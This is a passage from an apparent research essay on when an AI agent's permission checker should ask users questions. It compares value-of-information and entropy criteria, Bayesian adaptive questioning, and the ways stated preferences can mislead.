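where $b_y$ is the checker's belief after it hears answer $y$. The question is worth asking if its value exceeds the cost of answering it. For a new person, the checker has to estimate both $P(y)$ and $b_y$ from how earlier users answered and what they later chose.

Suppose a checker must judge ten similar actions, with a penalty of 10 for each wrong verdict and 1 for each question. Eighty percent of people would accept any given action. The checker could approve everything, ask about every action, or ask one general question whose answer predicts each decision with 95% accuracy.

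| Policy | Questions | Expected wrong verdicts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve all ten without asking | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| ask each time | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ask one general question | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The general question has a value of 15 because it lowers the expected loss due to wrong verdicts from 20 to 5. If only one action is ahead, asking about that action directly is better, but the general question is better once there are three actions ahead.

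The 95% matters because, with ten actions ahead, the general question beats asking each time only if its answer predicts more than 91% of the decisions. Even a checker that knew every traveller's exact acceptance rate would predict only about 89% of single decisions in the population divided over sharing a mobile number, and about 80% in the like-minded population.

A general question therefore works only if each person treats the ten actions in much the same way. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the permissions survey by Wu and colleagues, notes that people agree to share their location with one app but not another, so a general question about location would probably predict too little.

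### Reducing uncertainty or improving verdicts

A common alternative is to pick the question that most reduces uncertainty, usually measured by *entropy*. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes this approach, scoring a question by how far its answer shifts a model's probability towards the user's true goal.

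The two criteria can disagree. Suppose half of all travellers prefer a window seat and half an aisle seat, and a wrong seat is half as bad as being asked a question. Asking removes one bit of uncertainty but saves, on average, only 0.25 questions' worth of trouble per trip, so it isn't justified until the traveller has more than four trips ahead. Suppose also that one traveller in ten objects to having trips on the family calendar, and a wrong entry is as bad as being asked 20 questions. Asking removes only 0.47 bits but saves, on average, 2 questions' worth of trouble on the first trip alone.

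*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) tested both criteria on film ratings, using a model trained on 4,831 people to decide which film a test user should rate next. Choosing the film by the expected improvement in the final recommendation worked clearly better than choosing at random, especially when the user had rated few films. Choosing the film whose ratings had the highest entropy worked almost the same as choosing at random.

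They also point out that looking only one question ahead can miss pairs of questions that are worthless separately but valuable together. Learning only that a trip might be cancelled, or only that the traveller worries about losing money, may not change the verdict on a nonrefundable ticket, but learning both could.

The difference also shows up in language-model agents. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an agent that answers ambiguous questions, one that chooses its clarifying questions by value and one that chooses them by uncertainty. With a small language model and the loosest limits on message length, the value-based version asked 5.6 questions per request and scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness, while the uncertainty-based version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering without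 asking anything scored 0.495, so neither version gained much from its questions.

When the simulated users could also correct a wrong answer, the value-based version asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. This further supports approving actions that the person can easily undo.

The accuracy of a value calculation depends on the beliefs behind it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models estimate the value of each question themselves. In one task, similar to Ines's case, the agent saw a person's five earlier choices between flights and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the person would prefer. Across all tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a guessing game, when the penalty for each question became very large, it kept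 asking and scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The models presumably overestimated the value of the answers. Data on how much earlier users' answers improved the verdicts could correct such estimates.

### Bayesian adaptive questioning

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PEP, a method for questioning users that is built on population data. A later version of the paper, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, renames the method CAPE. The method asks what kind of answer someone wants from an assistant, such as how formal or detailed. For each task, 20 to 30 such criteria might matter, but a typical user cares about only two to four.

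The method starts with the complete profiles of earlier users, which record their preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. It learns how these preferences correlate by fitting a small linear regression for each criterion, which predicts a person's preference from their other preferences. When a newcomer answers a question, the method uses the answer in these regressions to update its predictions for every criterion it hasn't asked about.

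To choose the next question, the program can look for the criterion $c$ whose answer would most reduce the total uncertainty about the others:

$$I(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'}] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid v_c = v]\Big)$$

Here $v_c$ is the person's preference on criterion $c$, and the sum runs over the criteria not yet asked about. In one example, the first question is about conversational tone. The program next asks about humour if the user likes a casual tone, or about formal definitions if the user dislikes it. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including the preferences it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to fit that profile.

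Bose and colleagues tested the method on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. The table shows the average results across these four areas. A score of 0% means the answer suited the user no better than one written without information about them, and 100% means it suited them as well as one written from their true profile.

| Method | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
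| Language model told to ask useful questions | 5 | 25.3% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Population average | 0 | 75.5% |
| Bayesian adaptive questioning | 5 | 80.8% |

The paper mainly compares 80.8% with 68.5%. The population average is a more useful benchmark for a checker, and it beat reinforcement learning without any questions. Five well-used questions improved on that average by about 5 points. Reinforcement learning did badly partly because it received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. On the mathematical problems, it learned to ask every user the same questions.

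According to the abstracts of both versions, the Bayesian method needs 3 to 5 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. The detailed results vary more, from 2.5 times fewer on mathematics to more than 15 times fewer on social and commonsense questions, where reinforcement learning still did worse after asking 15 questions than the Bayesian method did after asking one.

The choice of questions made surprisingly little difference. On the judge's original scale, which ran up to 5, random questions scored only about 0.01 less than the best strategy in each area. Five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. Most of the benefit came from the correlations, and without them the results stayed close to the population average however many questions the program asked. Choosing well may matter more for a checker, because some of its mistakes are much worse than others and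 these strategies didn't take that into account.

Language models played all the users, each answering according to an assigned profile. Real people would be less consistent. A checker would also need some real users to supply complete profiles by answering dozens of questions, which most people would not finish.

### People who break the usual pattern

Choosing questions by their value can work worse for someone whose preferences don't follow the usual correlations, like the parent with the school run. The checker skips questions whose answers it predicts with confidence, so such a person never gets to correct the predictions that are wrong.

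In the ten-action example, the general question is wrong about 5% of decisions. If those errors all fall on the same people, one person in twenty gets ten wrong verdicts and has a loss of 101, while everyone else has a loss of 1, for an average of 6. Asking everyone about the first action as well would identify the people with wrong verdicts. If the checker then asked them about the other nine actions, their loss would fall to 11 and everyone else's would be 2, for an average of about 2.5. But if the errors were spread evenly across everyone, the extra question would raise the average from 6 to 6.5. The checker can use earlier users' records to find out which case applies.

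The test by Bose and colleagues is weak evidence about unusual people, because they left out every criterion that three or fewer users cared about. They do recommend telling people when an answer relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct those preferences.

Early mistakes can also affect later questions. *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering* (2012) criticizes earlier methods for calculating a question's benefit from a single estimated model. After one or two answers, that estimate may describe someone quite different, and the next question will then suit that other person. Averaging over the whole posterior reduces this risk, as it does for predictions.

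### Answers that differ from later choices

A person may sincerely say that the agent can handle small purchases and then refuse the first three. If the answer to the general question in the ten-action example predicted 85% of later decisions instead of 95%, the average cost would be 16, and the checker would do better to ask about each action. Designers therefore need to measure how well people's answers predict their later decisions. Bose and colleagues couldn't test this, because the same profile determined both a simulated user's answers and the score.

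*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways for people to convey their preferences to an AI agent: describing them and making choices. Choices worked at least as well for about three-quarters of the subjects. Subjects who let the description-based agent decide for them expected it to do better on average, but it did worse. People's own sense of which method represents them is therefore an unreliable guide. In DRACULA, too, people's decisions predicted better than their written rules.

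A setup question may work better as a concrete choice, such as "Would you take this $160 nonrefundable ticket or that $210 refundable one?", than as a general question like "How much do you value flexibility?", because the checker will later have to predict concrete choices. The choice is still hypothetical if no money changes hands. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about imagined everyday tasks, warns that their preferences may change once they experience an agent's errors and benefits. The checker should treat setup answers as weak enough evidence for a few real decisions to outweigh.

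### Preferences that people have not formed

Some questions fail because the person has no preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides product features into three kinds, following a distinction from economics. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples first for an *experience feature*, and they need an explanation for a *credence feature*, such as the difference between two fabrics.

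One study asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Nobody could answer every question outright. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether these new preferences would have lasted until a purchase. People also needed help with different features, so a fixed script would explain too much to some and too little to others.

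Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping agents for simulated users. GPT-5.2 led the user to the right item 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, but 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The models typically asked six to ten questions but almost never explained a technical feature unprompted.

Access to the user's past ratings made both models tested with it less accurate in all three product areas, and users ended up forming fewer preferences. Describing the example items fully raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 36% to 46%.

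Some preferences arise only when the person sees a particular option. *ACCORD* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who realizes they want checked luggage only after the agent shows them a fare that includes it. Direct questions can't bring out such a preference in advance. In *ACCORD*'s tests, which also used simulated users, the best model satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. These late preferences were among the hardest to satisfy.

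Permissions probably raise the same problem. Someone who has never rented a flat through an agent may have no view on whether it should send their payslips to a landlord, but may still click "yes" if a setup screen requires an answer. A language model answering for the person can also hide that they have no view. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) built agents from interviews with people and compared the agents' survey answers with those of the people interviewed. When offered two options, the people sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, even on charging electric cars, which the interviews hadn't covered.

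A checker's questions therefore need an "I don't know yet" option. If Ines picks it for payslips, the checker should store no preference, whatever her other answers suggest. When a landlord asks for them, the checker can show her which documents the agent would send, who would receive them and what they reveal, and then ask again. Reading this takes her more effort than answering a yes-or-no question, so it makes sense for sharing payslips but not for choosing a train seat.
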